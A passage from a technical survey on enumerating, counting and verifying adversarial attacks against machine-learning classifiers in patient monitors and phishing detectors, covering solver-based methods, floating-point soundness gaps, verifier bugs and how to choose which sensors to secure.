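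Patient monitors can work with much smaller networks. SHChecker's network for the Queensland data reached 98% accuracy with about 2,600 parameters. For such systems, the anomaly detector and the number of sensors are likely to limit complete enumeration before the size of the classifier does.

### Counting attacks

An analyst who can't list every attack may still want to know how many there are. For the 30-feature classifier, a formula gives the number of minimal attack sets. Counting is harder for neural networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that asks how many solutions exist when a computer can check each solution quickly. The proof matches violating inputs one-to-one with the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, so a program that counted the violating inputs would also count the formula's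 solutions.

A complete list also gives the count, so listing is at least as hard as counting. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* adds that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a constant factor of the true count.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* describes an exact method for counting violations that works with any complete solver. It rounds the inputs to a fixed number of decimal places, so that the count is finite, and starts with a box that contains all permitted inputs. It then uses the solver to check whether the box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the method stops dividing it. Adding up the inputs in the unsafe boxes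 gives the count, and those boxes form a list of attack regions.

On the two-neuron monitor from earlier, the method spends most of its effort along the edge of the attack region. With 10% changes, the attack points form a small triangle in one corner of the box and make up about 2.6% of the permitted inputs, which the paper calls the violation rate. The method first cuts the heart-rate range at 90 and finds the upper half safe. It then cuts oxygen at 93.2 and heart rate at 85.5, finding one half safe each time. After these three cuts, it has proved 87.5% of the inputs safe. But the triangle has a sloping side that box edges can't match, so the method has to keep cutting along it until it reaches the limit set by the rounding.

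On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took more than three hours. With five inputs, it was still running after 24. The paper therefore also presents CountingProVe, which estimates the violation rate:

| Network | Exact count | CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 64 hidden neurons | 196–234 minutes | 34–45 minutes |
| 5 inputs, 64 hidden neurons | over 24 hours | 121–124 minutes |
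| 10 inputs, 64 hidden neurons | over 24 hours | 300 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, 5 inputs, 300 hidden neurons | over 24 hours | 240–246 minutes |

CountingProVe works on smaller and smaller parts of the input space until an exact count is quick:

1. It tries the exact method for a fraction of a second.
2. If that fails, it samples some violating inputs and cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
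3. It keeps one side at random, discards the other and tries again.
4. Once an exact count succeeds after $s$ cuts, it multiplies the number of violations by $2^s$ to make up for the discarded parts, and by $2^{-\beta}$ as a safety margin.

A violating input survives $s$ random choices with probability $2^{-s}$, so multiplying the number of survivors by $2^s$ gives the right number on average. The safety margin lowers the average estimate to $2^{-\beta}$ times the true number, so by Markov's inequality a single estimate is too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. In the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.02, and the program repeated the procedure 350 times and kept the lowest estimate. This estimate serves as a lower limit because it is too high only if all 350 are, which has a probability of at most $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. Poor cuts can make the limit too low to be useful without making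 it less reliable.

Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the violation rate. For one of the collision-avoidance networks, the rate lay between 2.35% and 5.22%. The paper gives at least 99% confidence for such intervals, but that figure applies to each limit separately. Since either limit can fail, the guarantee for both together is about 98.4%.

The violation rate is the chance that a random input is an attack point, but attackers do not choose inputs at random. On the two-neuron monitor the rate is only 2.6%, yet an attacker who controls both sensors and knows where the triangle is will succeed every time. A reader also can't tell from the rate which sensors the attacker needs to control.

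### Estimating the regions with ε-ProVe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* presents ε-ProVe, which returns approximate regions. It replaces the solver with random sampling. The method first adds an output to the network that is negative exactly when an input violates the property. For an attack, this could be the score of the true label minus that of the wrong one. It then proceeds as follows:

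1. It takes a box, starting with all permitted inputs, and runs the network on 3,500 random points in it.
2. If no output is negative, it records the box as safe.
3. If every output is negative, it records the box as unsafe.
4. If the outputs are mixed, it cuts the box in half and returns to step 1 with each part.
5. It stops cutting when a box reaches a minimum size, which $\epsilon$ sets, and leaves any mixed box of that size out of both lists.

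A box in the safe list can still contain attack points, but probably not many. If more than 0.5% of the box were unsafe, each random point would miss the unsafe part with probability below 0.995, and all 3,500 points would miss it with probability below $0.995^{3500}$, or about 1 in 42 million. Even for a list of 10,000 boxes, the chance that any of them is more than 0.5% unsafe is well below 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to the unsafe list, where attack points make up at least 99.5% of each box.

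Sampling is much faster than exact counting. On two of the two-input networks, the sampling method ε-ProVe took less than half a second, while the exact method took more than three hours. ε-ProVe returned 335 and 251 safe boxes that covered at least 98% of the true safe area. It also returned 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds on a collision-avoidance network, and 545 boxes in about a minute on a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs.

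The paper also proves a guarantee about how much of the safe area the boxes cover. With the 0.5% tolerance, it holds only if every box fills more than 0.5% of the input space. Fewer than 200 boxes of that size fit, so it does not apply to the four lists above. The high coverage on the two-input networks is therefore an experimental result.

The 0.5% tolerance is a serious weakness for security analysis, especially with many sensors. Suppose an attack works whenever 15 readings are all in the lower half of their permitted ranges. The attack points fill only $1/2^{15}$ of the box, or about 0.003%. A sample of 3,500 random points would miss them about 90% of the time, and ε-ProVe would then record the whole box as safe. A solver that finished its search would find the attack. ε-ProVe is better suited to mapping large dangerous regions, for example to decide where a network needs more training,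 than to ruling out small ones that an attacker could search for.

### Stopping early

A partial list can still give a definite answer to a narrower question. If an attacker can alter at most three of 30 readings, there are at most 4,060 minimal attack sets, compared with up to 155 million if the attacker can alter any number of readings. The analyst can find them all by querying each of the 4,060 groups of three readings, then querying smaller subsets of the groups that allow an attack. The first round takes less than an hour at 0.78 seconds per query but two weeks at five minutes per query, so solver speed still matters even when the list is a reasonable length.

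Conclusions are harder to draw from a list that stops after a fixed number of sets. Izza and Marques-Silva stopped at 100 minimal attack sets per image, which took 253 seconds on average for a traffic-sign network and about two hours for a digit network. They scored each pixel by the share of the listed sets that contain it. The sets overlapped heavily, so the high scores are concentrated in a fairly small group of pixels. But the 100 sets are not a random sample of all minimal attack sets, because each one depends on the order in which the algorithm tests pixels. A pixel with a score of zero may still belong to many sets outside the list.

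### Comparison with heuristic search

Heuristic methods avoid a complete search by looking where attacks seem likely, so they can miss some. Haque and colleagues discuss one such method, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They recommend it when a system is too large for a solver or time is short, because it can return an imperfect attack where a solver might return nothing. It can also work with the original model, whereas SHChecker has to approximate some classifiers. However, penalties only discourage rule violations, so the program may return attacks that break constraints a solver would enforce.

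In their 2026 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues compared their solver-based method with three heuristic programs: DiCE, Growing Spheres and a method by Wachter and colleagues. These programs explain a label by finding an altered input that the classifier labels differently. All four methods had to find one such input for each of the 3,755 predictions, with no limit on the size of the changes.

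| Model | Method | Inputs found | Features changed (mean) | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Solver | 3,755 | 1.97 | 2.10 s |
| Boosted trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 0.48 s |
| Boosted trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 5.52 s |
| Boosted trees | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.59 | 41.13 s |
| Neural networks | Solver | 3,755 | 2.06 | 0.31 s |
| Neural networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 0.41 s |
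| Neural networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 27.55 s |
| Neural networks | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.12 | 4.16 s |

Only DiCE on boosted trees was faster than the solver, even though the solver's times include the extra step of guaranteeing the new label. The models were small, so these results don't contradict Haque and colleagues' general claim that heuristics are much faster. In this comparison, DiCE and Wachter's method also had to search separately for each wrong label, which slowed them down on models with more than two labels.

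Wachter's method failed on 294 predictions for the trees and 398 for the networks, although the solver found an altered input every time. An analyst using only this method could have mistaken those predictions for robust ones. DiCE failed only once, but without the solver nobody could have known whether an altered input existed in that case.

DiCE changed fewer features than the solver in about 13% of the cases for trees and 20% for networks. This can happen because the solver looked for a minimal set of features, which is not always a smallest one. A solver that minimised the number of changed features would never change more than DiCE, but each search could take longer.

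An analyst who wants a complete list of attacks can combine a heuristic search with a constraint solver. The heuristic runs first, and the analyst checks any attack it finds by running the classifier and the anomaly detector. The solver runs only when the heuristic finds nothing. Each attack the heuristic finds avoids a call to the solver, and the list is still complete if the search ends with the solver returning "unsatisfiable".

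## Whether the list matches the deployed model

A solver's guarantee applies to the formula it receives. If the formula differs from the deployed system, the list can include attacks that fail on that system and omit attacks that work.

An analyst can find false attacks by *replay*, feeding each listed input to the real system and checking the label. Replay cannot find missed attacks, because they are not on the list. Remedies for missed attacks depend on where the formula and the system differ.

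### Approximated classifiers

SHChecker encodes decision trees exactly but approximates logistic regression and neural networks. To test the encodings, Haque and colleagues classified each dataset's records with the original model, with an ordinary program that uses the approximation, and with the solver. They compared F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

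| Dataset | Model | Original | Approximation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGuard | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| HealthGuard | Neural network | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Queensland | Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Queensland | Neural network | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

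The tree's score was the same in all three versions on every dataset.

Haque and colleagues take the match between the last two columns as proof that the solver's constraints are correct. The match is some evidence that the constraints implement the approximation, but it shows nothing about the original model, because both versions share the approximation's errors. In addition, an F1 score measures a model's agreement with the true labels, so two models can have equal scores and misclassify different patients.

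A better test would count the records that the original and the solver's version label differently. If the Queensland network's accuracy fell as far as its F1 score, the two versions disagree on at least 9% of the records, or about 19,000. They may disagree more often on attacks, which tend to lie close to the boundary between two labels, where a small error can change the label.

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can prevent SHChecker from finding some attacks. It can also make SHChecker report false ones. Suppose a monitor outputs "alarm" when $\tanh(x)$ exceeds 0.5, which happens when $x$ is above 0.549. The first two terms of the Taylor series, $x - x^3/3$, exceed 0.5 only when $x$ is between 0.558 and 1.384 or below −1.942. If an attacker can move $x$ between −2 and 2, the solver misses every attack above 1.384 and reports false ones below −1.942.

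An attack that works only on the approximated model can hide a real one. Suppose the approximated model wrongly allows a false heart rate to cause an alarm by itself. After the solver reports $\{H\}$, the blocking clause excludes every larger set that contains heart rate, including $\{H,O\}$, which may work on the real monitor. The analyst should therefore replay each attack before blocking its set. If the replay fails, the analyst has to leave the set unblocked, make the approximation more accurate around that input, and run the solver again.

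For logistic regression and ReLU networks, the simplest remedy is the exact encoding described earlier. For curved activation functions, the analyst can use straight-line bounds, which keep every real attack but can add false ones, and then remove the false ones by replaying each listed attack on the deployed model.

### The pairwise detector

SHChecker's anomaly detector checks readings two at a time, so a hospital's detector that considers all the readings together may reject some of the listed attacks. Haque and colleagues rechecked SHChecker's attacks against such a detector. The results ranged from 97.1% to 100%, with the lowest for the Queensland data with k-means and changes of up to 10%. With changes of up to 30%, the results were 100% on every dataset.

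What these percentages measure is unclear. The table's heading is "Percentage of Successful Attacks", which would mean that the stricter detector accepted almost all the attacks and at most 2.9% were false. In the text, however, Haque and colleagues write that the detectors "identified" the samples "as attacks", and they attribute the higher percentages for larger changes to the samples' greater distance from normal data. That would mean the stricter detector caught almost every attack, so almost the whole list was false.

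The heading's interpretation is more plausible because the pairwise detector scores 100% throughout, and SHChecker's constraints require every attack to pass that detector. But the explanation about distance makes sense only under the other interpretation, so the test is weak evidence either way.

It also covers only the attacks that SHChecker found. An input might pass the hospital's detector but lie just outside one of SHChecker's polygons, and the solver would never report it. Larger polygons can prevent this. Suppose the detector accepts any input within a fixed distance of a normal record. Each pair of readings in that input is then within the same distance of the record's own pair. Polygons that extend at least that far around every record therefore exclude no attacks, and the analyst can replay the results on the real detector to remove the false ones.

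### Rounding

Most solvers analyse a model as if it calculated with real numbers. Deployed models use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. The order of operations can therefore affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. A monitor that raises an alarm when this sum exceeds 0.6 would do so in the first case but not in the second.

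Rounding can also break properties that a proof relies on. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, always rises with $x$. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that in 32-bit arithmetic the function falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.000003$.

A single decision tree only compares numbers, so rounding matters only when an input value almost equals a threshold. Neural networks add up many products, so rounding errors can build up. Solvers that look for the smallest change make this worse because their answers often lie at the boundary between labels, where rounding can add false attacks to the list or hide real ones.

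The effect seems to be tiny for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a program that certifies that no change up to a given size can alter an image's label. The program has a computer-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network uses real arithmetic. On three normally trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found changes that broke the guarantee, but only for size limits between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the networks' standard limits, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no such changes to the test images.

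Murray got different results after altering the networks' weights to enlarge the rounding errors. The change lowered the handwritten-digit network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program certified 9,549 of that network's 10,000 test images at the standard limit, but 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two networks, the search found 204 and 370 false certificates. The true counts may be higher, because the search could have missed some.

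In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that give wrong labels only under a certain numerical precision or order of addition. The same network could be 98.11% accurate on one system and 0.11% accurate on another. In one case, processing ten images at a time instead of one switched between the two. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the hidden behaviour in two of the five networks they built or their counterparts for another precision. However, one of those networks did not show this behaviour in any of the eight environments they tried.

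Both demonstrations require someone to tamper with the model. A hospital that trains its own classifier therefore faces less risk from rounding than one that installs a model from an untrusted supplier.

Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the permitted changes, and to certify an input only if the correct label's lead is large enough to absorb this as well. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false, and it still took only milliseconds per input. The same idea works for listing attacks. If rounding can change the difference between two scores by at most $r$, the analyst can replace the attacker's goal $s_j > s_c$ with

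$$s_j > s_c - r.$$

The solver then finds every real attack along with some near misses, which replay can remove.

Another option is to avoid floating-point numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), an early demonstration of the problem, suggests quantised networks, which use a small set of values. The binarised networks that translate exactly into SAT formulas are an extreme example.

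In principle, an analyst could also verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding, but this is not yet practical. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and inconclusive on the rest.

### Preprocessing, retraining and changing readings

Many systems process a reading before the classifier receives it. Suppose the decision-tree monitor, which outputs "alarm" when heart rate is above 95, uses the average of the last three readings. The patient's true heart rate is 90, and the attacker can raise a reading by 10%, to 99. With one false reading, the average of 90, 90 and 99 is 93, so the attack fails even though the list counts it as successful. Two false readings among the three would raise the average to 96 and trigger the alarm.

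Preprocessing can also hide attacks. Suppose the monitor replaces a missing heart rate with the average from its training data, which is 97. An attacker who blocks the sensor's signal causes an alarm without falsifying any number. The solver cannot find this attack if the formula cannot represent a missing reading. To cover such attacks, the formula must encode the preprocessing steps and every action the attacker can take, including blocking a signal.

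Replay removes the false attacks that a missing domain rule lets through, but only if it includes the program that rejects impossible readings. The analyst should therefore send the altered readings through the whole system rather than directly to the classifier.

Retraining changes the classifier's parameters, which can make new attacks possible and stop listed ones from working. With 5% changes, the attacker can raise a heart rate of 90 to only 94.5, so the original tree, with its threshold of 95, allows no attack. If retraining lowers the threshold to 93, the attack becomes possible. An attacker with a larger budget could submit a false reading of 96, which works on the original tree but fails if retraining raises the threshold to 97. Replaying the old list on the new model identifies attacks that no longer work but doesn't find those that have become possible, so the analyst has to encode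 the new model, and a new anomaly detector if there is one, and run the solver again.

A list can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because it applies to one set of true readings. If the patient's heart rate rises from 90 to 91, a 5% change can take it to 95.55, and the original tree becomes vulnerable. The analyst can cover such changes by giving the solver a range for each true reading instead of a single value.

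*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes a proposal by the US Federal Aviation Administration to require that an implementation match its intended behaviour "under foreseeable operating conditions". A proof about the classifier alone would not meet this standard, because it leaves out the preprocessing and the conditions of use.

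### Replay near the boundary

The result of a replay can depend on the computer and software if the altered input is very close to the boundary. The organisers of the neural network verification competition changed their rules in 2026 to deal with this. The earlier rules allowed a small tolerance in the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove that no counterexample existed while another submitted one that satisfied only the relaxed constraints, and both answers could count as correct.

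Under the new rules, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network with fixed software versions. If the output also satisfies its constraints exactly, the counterexample overrules any "unsatisfiable" result from other tools. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tools' results stand. A hospital could similarly replay attacks on the monitor's own hardware and software and list near misses separately.

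Most counterexamples still work when the network runs on different software. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier competition into C code and replayed the known counterexamples. For 206 of 208 properties, at least one counterexample still worked.

### Missed attacks and proof checking

Even if the formula matches the deployed system exactly, a bug in the solver can hide attacks. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to contain 206 counterexamples that fast attack methods could not find. They then ran several verifiers to see whether any wrongly reported that no counterexample existed.

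Three verifiers wrongly ruled out planted counterexamples. The 2023 version of Marabou ruled out 29, possibly because of a fault in how it used an outside solver. One version of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, ruled out ten. NeuralSAT made the same mistake as α,β-CROWN because both relied on a library that handled one type of network layer incorrectly. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Comparing the results of two solvers is therefore a useful check only if they do not share the faulty code.

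Such errors still occurred in the 2026 competition, where 8 of the 13 tools had at least one result that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one such result. A tool still in early development had 955 such results.

Marabou supports proof checking, which guards against these errors by having a separate program check the solver's proof whenever the solver reports "unsatisfiable". *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that this helps only if the checker is much simpler than the solver, since otherwise the checker would be just as hard to trust.

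The checker can have rounding errors too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which is one reason to use an external checker that has been proved correct. Rounding in the solver can also make a proof invalid even when its conclusion is true. The check then fails and the user gets a warning, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains.

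Proofs can be very large because the number of cases the solver has to split can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reduce this difficulty. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

When an analyst lists attacks, the solver's final "unsatisfiable" result also depends on the blocking clauses, so the checker has to confirm that each clause excludes only attacks already on the list. If the analyst uses MARCO, every protection set needs a proof as well. These proofs all apply to the encoded model. For SHChecker's approximated networks, a valid proof would show that the list is complete for the approximation, but the original network could still have other attacks.

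## Measuring and improving resilience with the list

A system is *k-resilient* if no attack within the stated budget succeeds by altering $k$ or fewer readings. The largest such $k$ is one less than the size of the smallest attack set. With 10% changes, a false heart rate alone defeats the tree monitor, so the monitor is 0-resilient. With 7% changes, an attacker needs two false readings to defeat the logistic-regression monitor, which makes it 1-resilient.

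Engineers used such measures before SHChecker. CPS-VO's *Resilience Requirements, Design, and Testing* (2016) describes three for comparing how well different configurations of power grid control systems withstand coordinated attacks on devices and data.

### Raising the cap until an attack appears

To find $k$, the analyst caps the number of altered readings at one and runs the solver. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the analyst raises the cap to two, then three, and so on. If the first attack appears at a cap of $m$, the system is $(m-1)$-resilient.

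This takes far less work than listing every attack, and it gives a partial answer if time runs out. If the solver rules out attacks on up to three readings but cannot finish the search with four, the system is at least 3-resilient. Any working attack sets an upper limit, even if a heuristic method found it. For example, an attack that alters six readings shows that the system is at most 5-resilient.

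The answer also depends on how far the attacker can move each reading. For the usual patient, the two monitors compare as follows:

| Change allowed | Tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | no attack | no attack |
| 5% | no attack | 2-resilient |
| 7% | 0-resilient | 1-resilient |
| 10% | 0-resilient | 0-resilient |

A value of $k$ therefore means little without the size limit that goes with it.

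Haque and colleagues report resilience separately for each of the attacker's goals. On the synthetic HealthGuard data, they give three examples:

| True label | Label the attacker wants | Sensors the attacker needs | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | High cholesterol | Heart rate, glucose, alcohol | 2-resilient |
| High blood pressure | Abnormal oxygen level | Systolic, diastolic, oxygen, breathing | 3-resilient |
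| High cholesterol | Excessive sweating | Heart rate, breathing | 1-resilient |

On the Queensland data, the classifier is 20-resilient against attacks that change "normal" to an alarm for low blood oxygen, so an attacker would have to falsify at least 21 of the 26 readings. Another attack goal on the same data required falsifying only eight readings. A hospital that worries about several wrong labels should use the lowest resilience value among them. Haque and colleagues do not state the size limit behind these results, which makes the results hard to compare with those for other systems.

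The paper also uses the term "resilient" inconsistently. In the case study of the patient with high cholesterol, it calls the tree "2-resilient" because an attacker needs two false readings. By the definition used for the table above, the tree would be 1-resilient. The conclusion also covers only one patient, and some other attacks on the same dataset need only one false reading.

### Resilience differs from patient to patient

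With 5% changes, the tree monitor resists every attack on the usual patient, whose heart rate is 90, but it is 0-resilient for a patient whose heart rate is 91.

A claim about the whole system has to hold for the most vulnerable patient. This standard is strict because almost any useful classifier places some patients close to a boundary between labels. Reporting how many patients reach each level of resilience is often more informative.

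*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for such a report on image classifiers. Its tool tries to prove that changing $k$ or fewer pixels to any values cannot alter the label a network assigns to an image. A 28 × 28 image contains about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ groups of five pixels, so the tool has to rule out many groups at once.

The tool first calculates a linear lower bound on the true label's lead over every other label. In this bound, each pixel can reduce the lead by at most a fixed amount. The tool subtracts the $k$ largest reductions, and if the true label still leads, no group of $k$ pixels can change the label. Otherwise, the tool divides the groups into smaller families, for example by requiring a particular pixel to be in the group. The bounds are usually tighter for a smaller family, so the tool can often rule it out. If a family contains only one group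 and the tool still cannot rule it out, it passes that group to a MILP solver.

One of Deng and colleagues' networks has 512 neurons and labelled all 100 test images correctly. Before running the tool, they used a fast search to find attacks on as many images as possible.

| Pixels the attacker can alter | Images with a known attack | Images proved safe | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
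| 4 | 28 | 70 | 2 |
| 5 | 43 | 52 | 5 |
| 6 | 54 | 29 | 17 |

No single value of $k$ describes this network well, because an attacker can defeat it on ten images by changing three pixels or fewer, while no change to six pixels defeats it on 29 others.

The table also shows that proofs quickly become harder as $k$ grows. Across all the networks that Deng and colleagues tested, the tool proved that 99.8% of the images without a known attack were safe when $k$ was 3, but only about 57% when $k$ was 6. The tool had a 30-minute time limit for most images.

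### Choosing which readings to secure

To secure a reading, a hospital makes sure that the true value reaches the classifier, for example by having the sensor sign its messages cryptographically. This rules out every attack set that contains the reading. For the tree monitor with 10% changes, the options are:

| Secured readings | Minimal attack sets left | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| none | $\{H\}$, $\{P,O\}$ | 0-resilient |
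| $P$, $O$ or both | $\{H\}$ | 0-resilient |
| $H$ | $\{P,O\}$ | 1-resilient |
| $H$ and $P$ | none | no attack within the budget |
| $H$ and $O$ | none | no attack within the budget |

The last two rows are the minimal protection sets, which are the minimal hitting sets of $\{H\}$ and $\{P,O\}$. A hospital that can secure only one sensor should choose heart rate, which raises the system from 0-resilient to 1-resilient. Securing the other two sensors instead would cost more and leave the system 0-resilient.

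To make a system $k$-resilient, a defender only has to secure at least one reading from every minimal attack set with $k$ or fewer members, so a defender with a lower target can work from a shorter list.

Some sensors are more expensive to secure than others. Let $w_i$ be the cost of securing reading $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the hospital secures it and 0 if not. The cheapest complete defence is the solution to

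$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i\in S} s_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every minimal attack set } S.$$

This is the weighted hitting-set problem. It is NP-hard in general, but a MILP solver can usually handle a few dozen sensors if the list of attack sets is not too long. Suppose securing $H$ costs 5, $P$ costs 2 and $O$ costs 3. The constraints are $s_H \ge 1$ and $s_P+s_O \ge 1$, so the cheapest solution is to secure $H$ and $P$ for a total of 7.

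This defence may fail for another patient, such as one with a heart rate of 80, a blood pressure of 150 and an oxygen saturation of 96. The tree outputs "stable" because oxygen is above 92. With 10% changes, an attacker can lower the oxygen reading to 90 and cause an alarm without changing the other two readings. Securing $H$ and $P$ does not prevent this. If the hospital has to protect both patients with the same sensors, it adds the constraint $s_O \ge 1$, and the cheapest defence becomes securing $H$ and $O$, at a cost of 8. Several attack goals can be combined in the same way.

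The hospital can also find the cheapest defence without the complete list, because the hitting-set search that Izza and Marques-Silva use for smallest protection sets extends to costs. For the first patient, it can run like this:

1. With nothing secured, the solver finds an attack, which shrinks to $\{H\}$.
2. The cheapest way to hit $\{H\}$ is to secure $H$ for 5. The solver then finds an attack through $\{P,O\}$.
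3. The cheapest way to hit both sets is to secure $H$ and $P$ for 7. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the search ends.

Readings are rarely all equally hard to falsify, but counting the altered ones treats them as if they were. An analyst can instead estimate the effort needed to falsify each reading and cap the total effort rather than the number of readings altered. Resilience is then measured by the total effort of the attack that requires the least.

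### Frequent sensors are not always the right ones to secure

As a simpler guide, Haque and colleagues propose counting how often each sensor appears in the attacks and securing the most frequent ones first. On the HealthGuard data with changes of up to 30%, most sensors appeared about equally often, though sweating and blood alcohol had less influence. Their chart for the Queensland data shows only eight of the 26 sensors, so it cannot guide a defence against a goal that requires 21.

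Such a ranking depends on whether the list contains only the minimal attack sets or all of them. The tree monitor has two minimal attack sets, $\{H\}$ and $\{P,O\}$. Each reading appears in exactly one of them, so the three readings tie, even though heart rate is the only one worth securing alone. If the analyst instead counts all five attack sets, heart rate appears in four and each of the others in three.

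A ranking can also put the wrong sensor first. Suppose a monitor adds breathing rate $B$ and temperature $T$. It outputs "alarm" if the temperature is abnormal, or if the heart rate is abnormal together with at least one of $P$, $O$ and $B$. All five of the patient's readings are normal, and the attacker can make any of them look abnormal. The minimal attack sets are

$$\{T\},\quad \{H,P\},\quad \{H,O\},\quad \{H,B\}.$$

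Heart rate appears in three of the four attacks, and each of the other readings appears in one. If a hospital secures heart rate first, it stops three attacks, but the attacker can still succeed with a false temperature, so the system remains 0-resilient. Securing temperature instead stops only one attack but makes the system 1-resilient. To stop every attack by securing only two sensors, the hospital has to choose $H$ and $T$, but the ranking gives no reason to choose $T$ second over $P$, $O$ or $B$.

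Recounting after each choice would help here, because $\{T\}$ is the only attack set left once the hospital has secured $H$. Even so, the hospital's first purchase would not have raised its resilience.

Something similar happens in detectors of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) calculates the least effort needed to get such a site past a detector. Each of 30 features describes the site as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Moving a feature one step towards "legitimate" counts as 1 unit of effort if the attacker can do it within a day, such as by changing where the page's links lead, and 4 units if it takes weeks, such as by building up web traffic. The search tries combinations of changes in order of total effort, so the first one that works requires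 the least.

Across four types of model, the three features that attackers changed most often accounted for 82% to 96% of all changes. In a boosted-tree detector, one of these features was the site's security certificate. Allagan and colleagues tripled the cost of changing it, but the median cost of the lowest-cost attack stayed at 2 because other low-cost changes still worked. When they repeated the test on a detector with only eight features, in which 99% of the lowest-cost attacks began with the certificate, the median rose from 2 to 3. The value of securing a frequently changed feature therefore depends on what other changes attackers can make.

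### Comparing models by the number of attacks

Haque and colleagues also use the number of attacks to compare classifiers. They found the most attack vectors against logistic regression and the fewest against the neural network, with the decision tree in between. They conclude that a hospital should choose the neural network over the tree if it wants a more robust system, although the network is slightly less accurate.

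The comparison is unreliable because SHChecker encodes only the tree exactly, so the counts for the other two models may miss real attacks and include false ones.

Even with exact encodings, a model with fewer attacks is not necessarily harder to attack. With 7% changes, the tree monitor has one minimal attack set, $\{H\}$, and the logistic-regression monitor has two, $\{H,O\}$ and $\{P,O\}$. But one false reading is enough to defeat the tree, while logistic regression requires two. With 5% changes, the tree is harder to attack, because it has no attacks and logistic regression still has one.

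A model can also have few attacks because it is inaccurate. A classifier that gives every patient the same label has none. On the diabetes data, SHChecker's neural network had an accuracy of 66%, while always predicting "no diabetes" would have had an accuracy of about 65%. A fair comparison should count only patients whom the models label correctly.

Allagan and colleagues compared their four models on 300 phishing sites that every model had detected. The models' accuracy on the test data ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median minimum attack cost was 2 for each of them. Changing the features made more difference. With only seven features, all easy for an attacker to alter, the median fell to 1 for every model. An eight-feature version barred attackers from making slow-changing features, such as web traffic, look fully legitimate. For each of the three tree ensembles, 17% to 19% of sites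 then had no successful attack, but logistic regression remained vulnerable on every site.

Chance can also affect a comparison, because training a neural network involves random choices set by a number called a seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that proven robustness varies greatly from seed to seed. One trained network of each type is therefore weak evidence about which type is safer. An analyst should train several of each type and compare, under the same budgets, the share of patients for whom each network is both correct and $k$-resilient.

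### Resilience to a different sample of patients

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) uses the word resilience in another sense, for a measure of whether a result on the test data would still hold if the data had been slightly different.

They build it from three conditions:

- A classifier is *stable* on an input if no permitted change alters its label.
- It is *robust* on an input if it is stable there and the label is correct.
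- It is *resilient* on an input if it is robust there and also stable on every nearby input.

"Nearby" means that no feature differs by more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$, which is separate from the attacker's budget. Nearby points represent other patients who could have been in the test data.

Suppose an attacker can change one reading on the tree monitor by up to 5 units. The monitor is robust for the usual patient, because the attacker can raise the heart rate to 95 but no higher. But a patient with a heart rate of 91 is vulnerable, because the attacker can raise it to 96. The monitor is therefore not resilient on the usual patient's readings if $\epsilon$ is 1.

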